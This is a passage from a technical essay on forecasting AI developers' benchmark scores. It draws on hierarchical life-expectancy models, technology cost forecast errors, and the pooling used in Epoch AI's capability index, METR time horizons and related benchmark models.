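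$$\ell_{c,t+1}=\ell_{c,t}+g(\ell_{c,t}\mid\theta_c)-\delta_{c,t+1}+\varepsilon_{c,t+1}$$

Every country has a δ in every period, which would make the model far too flexible if nothing held these terms down. Susmann and Alkema use a prior called the regularized horseshoe:

$$\delta_{c,t}\sim N^{+}\!\left(0,\;\frac{s^2a^2b_{c,t}^2}{s^2+a^2b_{c,t}^2}\right),\qquad b_{c,t}\sim \text{half-Cauchy}(0,1)$$

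Here $N^{+}$ is the positive half of a bell curve. The small number $a$ applies to all countries and periods and pulls every shock toward zero. Each $b_{c,t}$ applies to a single country and period. The half-Cauchy distribution occasionally produces very large values, so if there is strong evidence of a disaster, $b_{c,t}$ can become large enough to offset $a$ for that shock. The shock's spread is then close to $s$, which prevents absurdly large values. The analyst doesn't have to specify when or where disasters happened.

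Susmann and Alkema found 38 clear shocks in 22 countries with the model. The largest were in countries with well-documented crises, including Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cambodia and Lebanon. They then fitted the model with and without shock terms to data up to 2005–2010 and forecast men's life expectancy in 2015–2020 for 121 countries.

| | Without shock terms | With shock terms |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 80% intervals | 96.7% | 75.2% |
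| Average width of 80% intervals | 7.60 years | 3.11 years |
| Outcomes below the interval | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Outcomes above the interval | 1.7% | 19.8% |
| Median absolute error | 0.86 years | 0.92 years |

All countries in this model share one error size. Without shock terms, a few disasters inflate it, and even the most stable countries get intervals wide enough to cover a war. When shock terms account for the disasters, the shared error size is smaller and the intervals are less than half as wide, though the central forecasts are no more accurate.

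The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of including shocks, because the version without them assumes that errors are the same size in rich and poor countries. The 2013 model also has no shock terms, but it lets errors shrink as life expectancy rises, and its 80 percent intervals at the same forecast horizon were about 3.8 years wide on average. Much of the improvement from 7.60 to 3.11 could therefore have come from letting errors vary with life expectancy.

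The misses were also lopsided. In Europe, 29 percent of outcomes were above the interval and none were below it. The median error and the median absolute error there were both 1.10 years, so nearly all the European forecasts with large errors were too low. Shock terms can't fix an error that so many countries share, especially when outcomes are higher than forecast.

The model also does not account for pandemics. It draws each country's shock separately, so a disaster in one country does not make one in a neighboring country more likely, and the data stop before COVID-19. An analyst could add a shock common to all countries, but the data would provide only one value of it per period, so the prior would largely determine the estimated frequency of such shocks.

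For AI developers, the shocks would also have to change from negative to positive, because the most important jumps in scores are upward. A model that allows only negative shocks would treat a breakthrough as ordinary noise and widen every developer's interval.

### Japan and the record line

Japan has had the world's highest life expectancy for both sexes combined since 1980, so Raftery and colleagues used it to test forecasts of a leading country. A UN analyst working with data up to 1995 forecast that men's life expectancy would level off immediately. The hierarchical model correctly forecast that it would keep rising. One success in one country is not much evidence, but it fits a longer history in which life expectancy has repeatedly passed its supposed maximum.

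Life expectancy for Japanese men was 79 years in 2005–2010. The model's median forecast is 86.4 years for 2045–2050 and 95.2 for 2095–2100, with an 80 percent interval of 90.3 to 99.2 for the later period. No country had reached these forecast levels, so pooling can only extend the rates of increase that countries have had near the top of the observed range.

The median forecast implies a gain of about 0.90 years per five-year period, close to the average long-run rate of 0.84 across countries. Oeppen and Vaupel's line for the world record rises faster, by 1.11 years per period. If Japan kept up with that line, life expectancy for its men would reach 99.0 years by 2095–2100, just inside the forecast interval.

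The two rates differ partly because the record belongs to whichever country is ahead at the time. Iceland, for example, has held the men's record since 2000. If the leader slows down and a faster country passes it, the record follows the new leader, while the old leader's own series keeps its slower pace. A forecaster who applied the record's slope to Japan would be assuming that Japan will never have the kind of slowdown that led earlier leaders to lose the record.

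But changes of leader may not explain the whole difference. The record line starts in the mid-nineteenth century and includes large gains from lower child mortality, which rich countries cannot repeat. Raftery and colleagues cite a study by Bongaarts that removed this effect and found gains of about 0.75 years per five-year period in countries with low mortality. Progress at the AI frontier could similarly slow if developers used up an easy source of gains, even if the leader kept changing.

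A forecast will show a new leader only if the statistical model allows enough overtaking. The demographic model may allow too little, since one country overtakes the other in 24 percent of pairs in its forecasts, compared with 34 percent in the past. Pooling contributes to this by giving countries very similar long-run rates, so a country that is behind would catch up mainly by chance, and the standard deviation of the median forecasts across countries falls only from 6.4 years to 6.1 by the end of the century.

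Correlated errors make overtaking even less likely, because a shock that moves two series equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. Suppose one developer's central forecast is 3 points above a rival's, and both forecasts have a standard deviation of 3 points. The rival has a 24 percent chance of finishing ahead if the errors are independent, but only 16 percent if their correlation is 0.5.

Torri and Vaupel avoided part of the problem by reversing the order of the forecast. According to Raftery and colleagues, they first forecast the leading country's life expectancy, as a series with a constant average gain, and then forecast each country's gap to the leader. The highest national life expectancy over time is one long, fairly regular series, so this method uses the best data for the most important quantity. However, they modelled the gap with a process that can never reach zero, so a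 follower can come close to the leader but never overtake it. For AI, this approach could forecast the frontier but not which developer will lead.

### The frontier as a maximum

The best score at a given date is the maximum of all the developers' scores, and a maximum has a different distribution from any of its parts. Take three developers whose future scores have the same centre and independent bell-curve errors with standard deviation σ. The best score is below *x* only if all three are, so in units of σ from the centre

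$$P(M\le x)=\Phi(x)^3$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve and φ is its density. The average of the maximum is then

$$E[M]=3\int x\,\varphi\,\Phi^2\,dx=6\int\varphi^2\,\Phi\,dx=3\int\varphi^2\,dx=\frac{3}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\approx 0.85$$

The first step integrates by parts. The second works because φ² is symmetric, so we can replace Φ with its average value of one half. A similar calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.75. The frontier is therefore 0.85σ above the common centre on average, and it is less variable than any one developer's score, because one developer's disappointing result matters little if another does well.

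To add a shared shock, split each error into a common part with variance ρσ² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The common part moves all three scores together, so it passes straight through to the maximum. Only the separate parts give the developers a chance to beat one another. Therefore

$$E[M]=0.85\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},\qquad \text{SD}(M)=\sigma\sqrt{\rho+0.56\,(1-\rho)}$$

| Error correlation | Three developers: average above centre | Three developers: standard deviation | Six developers: average above centre | Six developers: standard deviation |
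|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85σ | 0.75σ | 1.27σ | 0.64σ |
| 0.3 | 0.71σ | 0.83σ | 1.06σ | 0.77σ |
| 0.5 | 0.60σ | 0.88σ | 0.90σ | 0.84σ |
| 0.8 | 0.38σ | 0.95σ | 0.57σ | 0.94σ |
| 1 | 0 | σ | 0 | σ |

A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence will therefore put the frontier too high and make its interval too narrow. Using a single developer's interval for the frontier puts it too low. With three equal developers and independent errors, the frontier would be above a single developer's 80 percent interval 27 percent of the time and almost never below it. With a correlation of 0.5, the frontier would still be above the interval 22 percent of the time.

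The effect remains when one developer is ahead, as is usually the case. In the earlier example of two developers 3 points apart, the average frontier is 0.6 points above the leader's central forecast if the errors are independent, and 0.25 points above it if their correlation is 0.5. The effect also grows with time. If σ rises from 2 points at one year ahead to 4 points at three years, the average frontier of three equal and independent developers rises 1.7 points more over those two years than each developer's central forecast.

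These calculations require sound developer forecasts. If three developers have the same true rate of progress and each has only three releases, with a standard error of 4.2 points a year as in the example, the highest of their fitted rates will be too high by 3.6 points a year on average. Partial pooling reduces this error, but the leader's pooled forecast still leaves out the chance that another developer will be ahead, so it is not a forecast of the frontier.

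The practical solution is to simulate all developers together, including the shocks they share, and record the best score in each simulated future. Those best scores give the forecast interval for the frontier. Its lower end can't be below the current best score, because that score remains the best until a model beats it.

The result depends heavily on σ and ρ. A wrong σ makes the interval for a single developer too wide or too narrow without moving its centre, but for the frontier it also moves the centre. With six equal and independent developers, assuming a σ of 4 points when the true value is 3 raises the central forecast by about 1.3 points.

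## Forecasts tested across many technologies

The typical size of a forecast error, σ, is hard to estimate well from six developers with a few releases each. Other technologies have longer records, which show how far simple extrapolations tend to miss. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured these errors using the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and several dozen industrial chemicals.

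### A random walk for each technology

If $y_t$ is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year *t*, then

$$y_{t+1}=y_t+\mu+n_{t+1},\qquad n_{t+1}\sim N(0,K^2)$$

The drift μ is the average yearly change and the volatility *K* is the size of a typical shock. Each technology has its own values, such as a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24 for transistors, and −0.02 and 0.08 for aluminium. The life expectancy model is also a random walk with drift, but its drift depends on the level of life expectancy, and each country's drift is estimated partly from other countries' data.

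Farmer and Lafond forecast costs by averaging the last *m* yearly changes and extending that average from the latest cost. The forecast error has two sources. Each future shock adds $K^2$ to the variance, so after τ years the shocks contribute $\tau K^2$. (In this section, as in the paper, τ is the number of years ahead, not the between-series spread.) The average change, which estimates the drift, has a variance of $K^2/m$, and its effect on the forecast error grows in proportion to τ, so it contributes $\tau^2K^2/m$.

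The volatility is also an estimate, $\hat K$. Dividing each error by it gives an expected squared error, Ξ, of

$$\Xi=\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)\cdot\frac{m-1}{m-3}$$

Farmer and Lafond mostly used five changes, which makes the last factor 2. It is that large because some five-year windows happen to be calm, so the estimated volatility is too low and ordinary errors are very large relative to it. The table shows the calculation for this window. The last column shows how often an 80 percent interval would contain the outcome if the forecaster treated the estimated drift and volatility as exact.

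| Years ahead | Future shocks (τ) | Error in the drift (τ²/5) | Expected squared error Ξ | Correct 80% half-width, in multiples of the estimated volatility | Coverage if estimates are treated as exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 69% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 4.8 | 58% |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 8.4 | 50% |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 200 | 15.3 | 40% |

### Pooling the errors

The right-hand side of the formula contains neither the drift nor the volatility. So errors for transistors and aluminium should follow the same distribution once each error is divided by the technology's own estimated volatility, and a forecaster can pool them. Farmer and Lafond took each past year with enough earlier data and forecast every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391 forecasts.

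The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks in neighbouring years are correlated, so a bad year for costs tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter θ for this correlation. Five changes are far too few to estimate θ for each technology, so they gave all technologies the same value, 0.63, which made the predicted errors match the observed ones.

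The method therefore pools θ and the shape of the error distribution completely, but doesn't pool the rate of progress at all. Farmer and Lafond point out that the other technologies affect only the width of the interval for solar panels, not the central forecast. Using 33 yearly changes, they estimated a chance of about 5 percent that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The same formula gives a median price of roughly 15 cents per watt in 2030, down from 82 cents, with an 80 percent interval from 4 to 56 cents.

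Many of the 6,391 forecasts overlap, and a fifth of them come from the 79-year series for milk, so they provide less evidence than 6,391 independent forecasts would. Farmer and Lafond allowed for the overlap by simulating data sets with the same structure, and giving every technology equal weight made little difference. They also chose θ to match the same errors they used to test it, much as Clark chose the widening factor for mortality forecasts. But a single value of θ had to fit the errors at twenty horizons, and the pooled errors also had roughly the predicted distribution. A θ of 0.25, the average of the estimates for individual technologies, failed the same test.

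The choice of technologies is a bigger concern. Farmer and Lafond collected whatever records were available, then dropped 13 of 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to drop. The error formula doesn't depend on the drift, so leaving out technologies that never improved may not matter much, but leaving out any that stopped improving would make the test easier. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgartner, Way and colleagues list this kind of selection among the field's common problems. Even for the remaining technologies, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slower than forecast.

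### Production as a predictor

The intervals might be narrower if the forecasts used a better predictor than time. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft, cost falls by a constant fraction each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested the law on 51 of the same technologies, again with a window of five changes. Their forecasts used the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have.

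Even with this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than extrapolating costs over time. Cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out good and bad years. For the plastic PVC, the standard deviation of yearly growth was about 14 percentage points for production but only 2.4 for cumulative production. Because cumulative production grows so steadily, it provides almost the same information as the date. For solar panels, both methods forecast a fall of about 12 percent a year, and Wright's law reduced the estimated volatility by only 5 percent.

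Computing power could be a similarly disappointing predictor of a single developer's scores if it has also grown steadily. It might still help explain differences between developers, which the history of one technology cannot show. It would also matter if its growth suddenly slowed, because an extrapolation over time would miss the change.

The follow-up also shows that the pooled part of the method is uncertain. Lafond and colleagues set θ to 0.23 in their time-based forecast of solar prices. This was the average of the technologies' separate estimates, but the earlier paper had rejected almost the same value on nearly the same data. At long horizons, a θ of 0.63 gives intervals about 15 percent wider than a θ of 0.23.

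Neither paper tries partial pooling of the rates, but the published estimates suggest that it would help. Among the 40 chemicals in the follow-up, costs fell by an average of 6.5 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points between chemicals. By a rough calculation, about half of that variance is sampling error, which leaves a true spread of 1.9 points. A rate estimated from five changes in a typical chemical has a standard error of 2.9 points, so partial pooling would give the chemical's own rate a weight of only about 30 percent. (Dropping the technologies that didn't improve probably makes the spread look smaller than it is.)

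### Tests on later data

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared cost forecasts for energy technologies, starting from various earlier years, with the costs observed in 2019. They had both expert and statistical forecasts for six technologies. The statistical forecasts, based on time or production, captured the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to those costs. But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology.

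Farmer and Lafond found the opposite bias at long horizons, so neither result supports a general correction. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a statement from the climate research centre CMCC, co-author Laura Diaz Anadon cautions that the study covers one period and a group of correlated technologies. If a shared shock lowered all six costs, the test provides little more than one observation.

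More recent work from the same Oxford group also pools the shape of the growth curve. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) compares adoption histories for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and finds that their S-curves have similar shapes. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, reports that a single asymmetric curve explains nearly 95 percent of the variance and that forecasts based on it were well calibrated on past data.

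This is closer to the life expectancy model, in which all countries' gains follow the same type of curve. It also has a similar weakness, because the data include only technologies with a complete S-curve. Forecasting a young technology this way means assuming that it will develop as the mature ones did.

The width of the intervals also depends on details of the method. For the world's solar output in 2050, the thesis gives a 90 percent interval of 13 to 470 petawatt-hours, while Wagenvoort and colleagues give 18 to 290 in the working paper. The medians are close, at about 80 and 85. Wagenvoort also found that standard fitting methods tend to put the top of an S-curve too low, even after 30 percent of the curve is visible. Fitting an S-curve to AI scores before progress has clearly slowed could lead to the same error.

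### Jumps and related capabilities

Other series could also give early warning if advances in one capability tend to come before advances in related ones. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) examined this possibility in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, as part of a study of 1.74 million electronic components from distributors' catalogues. A capability here is one property of one kind of component, such as the number of logic cells in a programmable chip. Its frontier is the best level that the top 1 percent of a year's products have reached so far, and an advance is a rise in that frontier of more than about 26 percent from one observed year to the next.

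For each year from 2005 to 2023, M'Hamdi and Jeong fitted two statistical models to data from earlier years and predicted which of 204 capabilities would advance. One model used four facts about the capability's own history, and the other added 20 indicators, mostly about the surrounding products and their manufacturers. Two of these indicators recorded recent advances in other capabilities of the same kind of component.

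The added indicators made the forecasts worse. One measure of accuracy is how often a capability that advanced had received a higher probability than one that did not, and guessing would score 0.5. The indicators lowered this score by 0.042 on average, and they lowered it in 15 of the 19 years. The larger model was also badly overconfident. It gave 40 capabilities a 30 to 40 percent probability of advancing, and only four advanced.

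Even the simpler model was barely useful. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for an advance, 0 for none), was 0.0980. About 11 percent of the 2,393 predictions were followed by an advance. Giving every capability that probability would have scored slightly better, at 0.0975, though nobody could have known the exact figure beforehand.

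This is only weak evidence against using related capabilities, because M'Hamdi and Jeong report no separate test of those two indicators. Some early fits used as few as 55 observations, and many values were missing. Both models gave each predictor the same effect in every capability, so the study provides little evidence about partial pooling. It is better evidence of the risk of adding many predictors to short records, which forecasters would be tempted to do with AI developers.

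The component frontiers also moved in jumps. In 29 capabilities that M'Hamdi and Jeong examined closely, 49 of the 63 episodes of substantial advance lasted a single observed year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first step accounted for 79 percent of the gain on average. Both figures probably exaggerate how sudden progress was. A record can never fall, so its graph can only stay flat or step upward, and a gap in the data can turn several years of progress into one step. The windows also start with a large gain by definition.

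A method that estimates volatility from a short window works poorly when scores rise in jumps. Suppose a developer's best score has a 20 percent chance of rising by 10 points in each period and otherwise stays the same. About a third of five-period windows then contain no jump, and from such a window the method forecasts no change, with an interval of zero width. Pooling volatility across developers would usually prevent the zero-width interval, because some other developers' scores would have jumped.

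Farmer and Lafond found little sign of unusually large shocks in their cost data, but many of those costs are yearly averages, which smooth out sudden changes. In their simulations, occasional large shocks increased forecast errors mainly at short horizons. AI forecasts often cover only the next few releases, so large shocks could matter more for them.

### From costs to AI scores

Pooling forecast errors requires a weaker assumption than pooling rates of improvement. Developers can improve at different speeds, as long as their forecast errors are similar once divided by each developer's own volatility. But the technologies in the collection are largely chemicals, many with records that end around 1972, so their errors may be a poor guide to those of AI developers.

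Cost has a natural scale, on which a halving means the same thing at any price, although even this is imperfect because a modern television is much better than an old one. The ECI has no such scale. Nothing outside the index guarantees that 5 points near 150 represent as much progress as 5 points near 100. If they don't, a developer's drift and volatility will appear to change as its scores rise. The index's arbitrary reference points are not a problem, because a random walk uses only differences between scores. METR's time horizon is measured in minutes, so its logarithm is more like the logarithm of a cost.

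The correlation between shocks probably wouldn't carry over to AI scores either. These scores contain measurement error, and if one is too high by luck, the change before it is too large and the change after it is too small. Errors in neighbouring changes thus tend to have opposite signs, whereas in the cost data they tended to have the same sign. So using a θ of 0.63 for AI scores could make long-range intervals much too wide.

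Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises with a technology's rate of improvement, and a straight line through the 53 technologies explains 87 percent of the variance in volatility. If the same is true of AI developers, intervals based on a shared error size are most likely to be too narrow for the fastest-improving developer.

Nevertheless, some pooling of error sizes is almost unavoidable with so few releases. A developer with three releases has only two changes to estimate both drift and volatility from. Under the random walk, the 80 percent interval for its next release extends 3.8 times the estimated volatility on either side of the forecast. If the volatility were known from other developers' records, the multiple would be 1.6, and the interval would be about half as wide on average. The earlier example of a three-release developer avoided this problem by treating the scatter as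 known.

The volatility would have to be estimated from developers scored on the same index, because a percentage change in the cost of a chemical cannot be converted into index points. Data on other technologies can only suggest how forecast errors grow with the horizon and how often very large errors occur.

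## Statistical models of AI test scores and what they pool

The scores that a forecaster would extrapolate are themselves estimates. Researchers infer an AI model's ECI score or time horizon from many test results at once. Several of the statistical models they use already pool information across benchmarks, tasks or subjects, but pooling across developers is rare.

### How Epoch AI estimates the index

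The ECI uses item response theory, a family of methods for comparing students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the framework behind the index, because a single benchmark can miss even large differences between AI models. In the version that Epoch AI now uses, the expected score of AI model *m* on benchmark *b* is

$$\mu_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

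where $C_m$ is the AI model's capability (its ECI score), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. An AI model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope controls how quickly the expected score changes around that point. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 140 to 150 on the ECI therefore raises the expected score from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

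Actual scores scatter around the expected score. Epoch AI describes the scatter with a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}_{m,b}\sim\text{Beta}\bigl(\mu\kappa,\,(1-\mu)\kappa\bigr),\qquad \kappa=\frac{1-4\sigma_b^2}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

A beta distribution of this form has a variance of $\mu(1-\mu)/(\kappa+1)$. Since $\kappa+1$ equals $1/(4\sigma_b^2)$, the standard deviation is $2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. The standard deviation equals $\sigma_b$ when the expected score is 50 percent and shrinks toward zero as the expected score approaches 0 or 100 percent.

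Dividing the standard deviation of a score by the steepness of the curve, $\alpha_b\,\mu(1-\mu)$, gives the approximate standard error of a capability estimate based on that score alone, $2\sigma_b/\bigl(\alpha_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}\bigr)$ in ECI points. If $\sigma_b$ is 0.1 and the expected score is 50 percent, this is 1.9 points for ARC-AGI and 5 points for WeirdML. At an expected score of 95 percent, the standard errors rise to 4.4 and 11.5 points, so a benchmark provides little information about an AI model that has nearly mastered it. Epoch AI includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent after rescaling.

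The priors determine what the index pools.

| Parameter | Prior | Pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of each AI model | Uniform from −50 to 50 | None |
| Difficulty of each benchmark | Uniform from −50 to 50 | None |
| Slope of each benchmark | Lognormal, with a spread estimated from the data | Partial |
| Noise of each benchmark | Lognormal, with a centre and spread estimated from the data | Partial |

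(Capability and difficulty are on a raw scale here, before the conversion to ECI points.)

A quantity has a lognormal distribution when its logarithm follows a bell curve. The prior for the spread of the slopes is centred on 0.5, so a typical slope differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6. When a new benchmark has only a few results, the model therefore estimates its slope and noise level largely from the other benchmarks.

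For AI models, Epoch AI says that it makes no assumptions about how capability relates to release date, organization or computing power, so the index treats two releases from the same developer like any other two models. This is sensible for a measure of capability. If the index pulled each score toward its developer's trend, the scores would lie closer to the trend than the models' true capabilities do. A forecaster who then fitted a trend to the scores would underestimate the scatter and make the forecast intervals too narrow.

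But a forecaster could replace the flat prior on capability with a developer's trend and fit everything to the benchmark results in one step:

$$C_m\sim N(a_d+b_d\,t_m,\;s^2),\qquad b_d\sim N(\beta,\tau^2)$$

Here *d* is the developer of AI model *m*, $t_m$ is the model's release date, $b_d$ is the developer's rate of progress, and τ is again the between-series spread. This specification would be the closest equivalent of the life expectancy model, with a straight line in place of the double-logistic curve. It would use each result only once and carry the uncertainty in the scores through to the forecast.

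Epoch AI's choices about the data also affect the scores. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, more than the 41 in its overview, and reports scores for 264 AI models. Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores zero, and corrects for known errors in the questions. For example, 43 percent of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath had errors, so a raw score of 40 percent becomes about 70 percent. If an AI model was tested at several settings, such as different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI uses its best score on each benchmark. This is meant to capture the upper end of the model's capability, but a model tested at more settings also has more chances to score well by luck.

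### One slope for every AI model

METR's time horizon originally involved no pooling across AI models. The test suite contains about 230 tasks in roughly 80 families of similar tasks, and METR fits a separate curve for each AI model *a*:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_a(\ln h_a-\ln t)}}$$

This is the probability of success on a task that a human completes in time *t*. The parameter $h_a$ is the 50 percent time horizon, and the slope $\beta_a$ controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent time horizon is $h_a(1/4)^{1/\beta_a}$.

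Until March 2026, the method accidentally included a form of shrinkage. A penalty in the fitting procedure pulled every slope toward zero, and a slope of zero would mean that task length makes no difference. Removing the penalty lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent AI models by up to 20 percent. Alexander Barry reports this in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and also tests whether pulling the slopes toward their average would work better. Barry left out one AI model's results on one family of tasks, refitted the curve, predicted the missing results, and repeated this for every combination of AI model and task family. The predictions kept improving as the pull became stronger. At its strongest, the pull gives all AI models the same slope, which is complete pooling, and this version was the most accurate of those compared on both measures.

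The separate slopes did worse because they are noisy. Barry altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon at the time, so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This change can only improve the model's record, yet its estimated 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without the occasional failures on easy tasks the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

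The note's other figures imply that sharing the slope lowers Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes and raises its 80 percent horizon from 70 minutes to about 95. It also makes the 80 percent horizon the same fraction of the 50 percent horizon for every AI model, roughly a fifth, so a forecaster who tracks both effectively has only one series.

Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks to avoid relying on one definition of accuracy. The shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of the 12 resulting scores.

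Nguyen and Fithian also pooled the relationship between human time and difficulty. METR assumed that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It had tried more flexible curves without success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each AI model. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one flexible curve, *f*, for all the models. This curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

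Their fuller statistical model also pools partially over tasks:

$$\theta_i=f(\log_2 T_i)+\xi_{F(i)}+\varepsilon_i$$

The difficulty $\theta_i$ of task *i* is the value expected from its human time $T_i$, plus a deviation shared by all tasks in its family, plus a deviation of its own. Both deviations come from bell curves whose widths Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data. This version and a simpler one with only the shared curve both beat the shared-slope method on all 12 scores. The improvement was largest for AI models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, but for most individual AI models it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

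Repeated attempts at the same task also add much less information than attempts at new tasks. If attempts were independent, an AI model would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60 percent of tasks, but the actual figure was 83 percent.

The results support pooling the slope, but a forecaster needs developers' rates of progress. The slope describes how an AI model's success depends on task length, and AI models may well be more alike in this than developers are in their rates of progress. The tests also held out tasks instead of later AI models, and Nguyen and Fithian did not use release dates in the fit. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that predicting left-out results well does not guarantee a good forecast. It fits four plausible trends to METR's data with a Bayesian statistical model. The trends predict left-out results almost equally well and agree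 about the past, but they differ greatly about the future.

### Subjects, domains and developers

HiBayES, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, makes partial pooling available for many kinds of AI tests. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which correctly answered 47 percent of 1,257 coding questions and 84 percent of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all questions gives about 78 percent, which is close to the reasoning score because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model treats coding and reasoning as two draws from a common distribution and puts overall performance about halfway between the two scores.

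Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method particularly when there are fewer than about 20 results per test. With so little data, much depends on the prior for the differences between domains. Their example uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. This choice makes little difference in the example because it has thousands of questions. But if a domain had only ten questions and five right answers, the estimate for that domain would give its own data a weight of only 2 percent if the true spread between domains were 0.1, and 38 percent if it were 0.5.

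*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) pools across 56 subjects in a similar way. A single number, λ, controls how strongly the method pulls an AI model's ability in each subject toward one general ability, and an infinite λ gives complete pooling. Luettgau and colleagues mention families of AI models from the same developer as another possible level of the hierarchy, but none of their worked examples includes that level.

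The most direct estimates of differences between developers come from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They regressed the scores of 809 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, on the computing power used in training, the period of release and the developer. Ten major developers each get their own estimate, with no pooling. All other developers fall into three groups by the size of their AI models, with complete pooling within each group, so every developer in a group gets the same estimate.

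Mertens and colleagues attribute 14 to 18 percent of the differences in scores to the developer. They estimate that Microsoft uses computing power about 60 times as efficiently as small developers do, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. But efficiency also varies within a developer. After allowing for developer and period, AI models at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If this variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate of a developer's efficiency has a standard error of a factor of 2.8 when based on two AI models and 1.5 when based on twelve. Partial pooling might therefore change the ranking of developers, as it changed the ranking of cities in Efron and Morris's study of toxoplasmosis.

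These are differences in the level of efficiency, so they don't show whether some developers improve faster than others. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* finds that developers improve more in the categories where they trail their competitors. If the same holds for overall capability, a developer's expected gain depends on how far behind it is, and a hierarchical model that gives each developer a fixed rate of improvement would not account for this.

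Computing power looks like a more useful predictor here than production was for the costs of single technologies. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to it, but the leading developers often don't publish how much they use. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record on 62 AI models up to August 2026. Of the 27 closed models, whose developers do not release their parameters, 19 had no estimate of training computing power, including all those released in 2026. Only seven of the 62 models had both such an estimate and a METR time horizon. A regression on seven models could hardly improve a forecast, and treating the missing values as random would be wrong because they come mostly from the most advanced developers.

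### Four scales and a link between releases

In September 2026, researchers extended the ECI from one scale to four. Their version comes closest to pooling within a developer, because it uses each release to help estimate the next.

The researchers wanted to compare AI models with people, but a single scale does this badly. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on the difficult science questions of GPQA, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. If one number represented capability, whoever did better on one test would also tend to do better on the other.

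The four-axis index gives every test-taker four abilities, and every benchmark four positive weights that reflect how much it depends on each ability. The expected score is

$$\mu_{m,b}=g_b+\frac{1-g_b}{1+\exp\left(-\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4}a_{bk}\theta_{mk}-d_b\right)\right)}$$

where $\theta_{mk}$ is the ability of test-taker *m* on axis *k*, $a_{bk}$ is the weight that benchmark *b* gives to that ability, $d_b$ is its difficulty and $g_b$ is the score from random guessing. Because the formula adds up the weighted abilities, strength in one can compensate for weakness in another. The scatter around the expected score again follows a beta distribution.

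The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on that one ability. Fluid Intelligence covers abstract puzzles. Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning covers tests such as GPQA, and Agentic Capabilities covers long tasks such as freelance projects and software repairs. Legacy QA mainly covers older question-answering tests.

The statistical model has very little data for so many parameters. In a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each benchmark, only 6 percent of the cells contain a score. The model must estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. The researchers first fitted it without further assumptions, and repeated runs of the fitting algorithm converged on two different sets of axes. Many combinations of abilities and weights explained the scores equally well.

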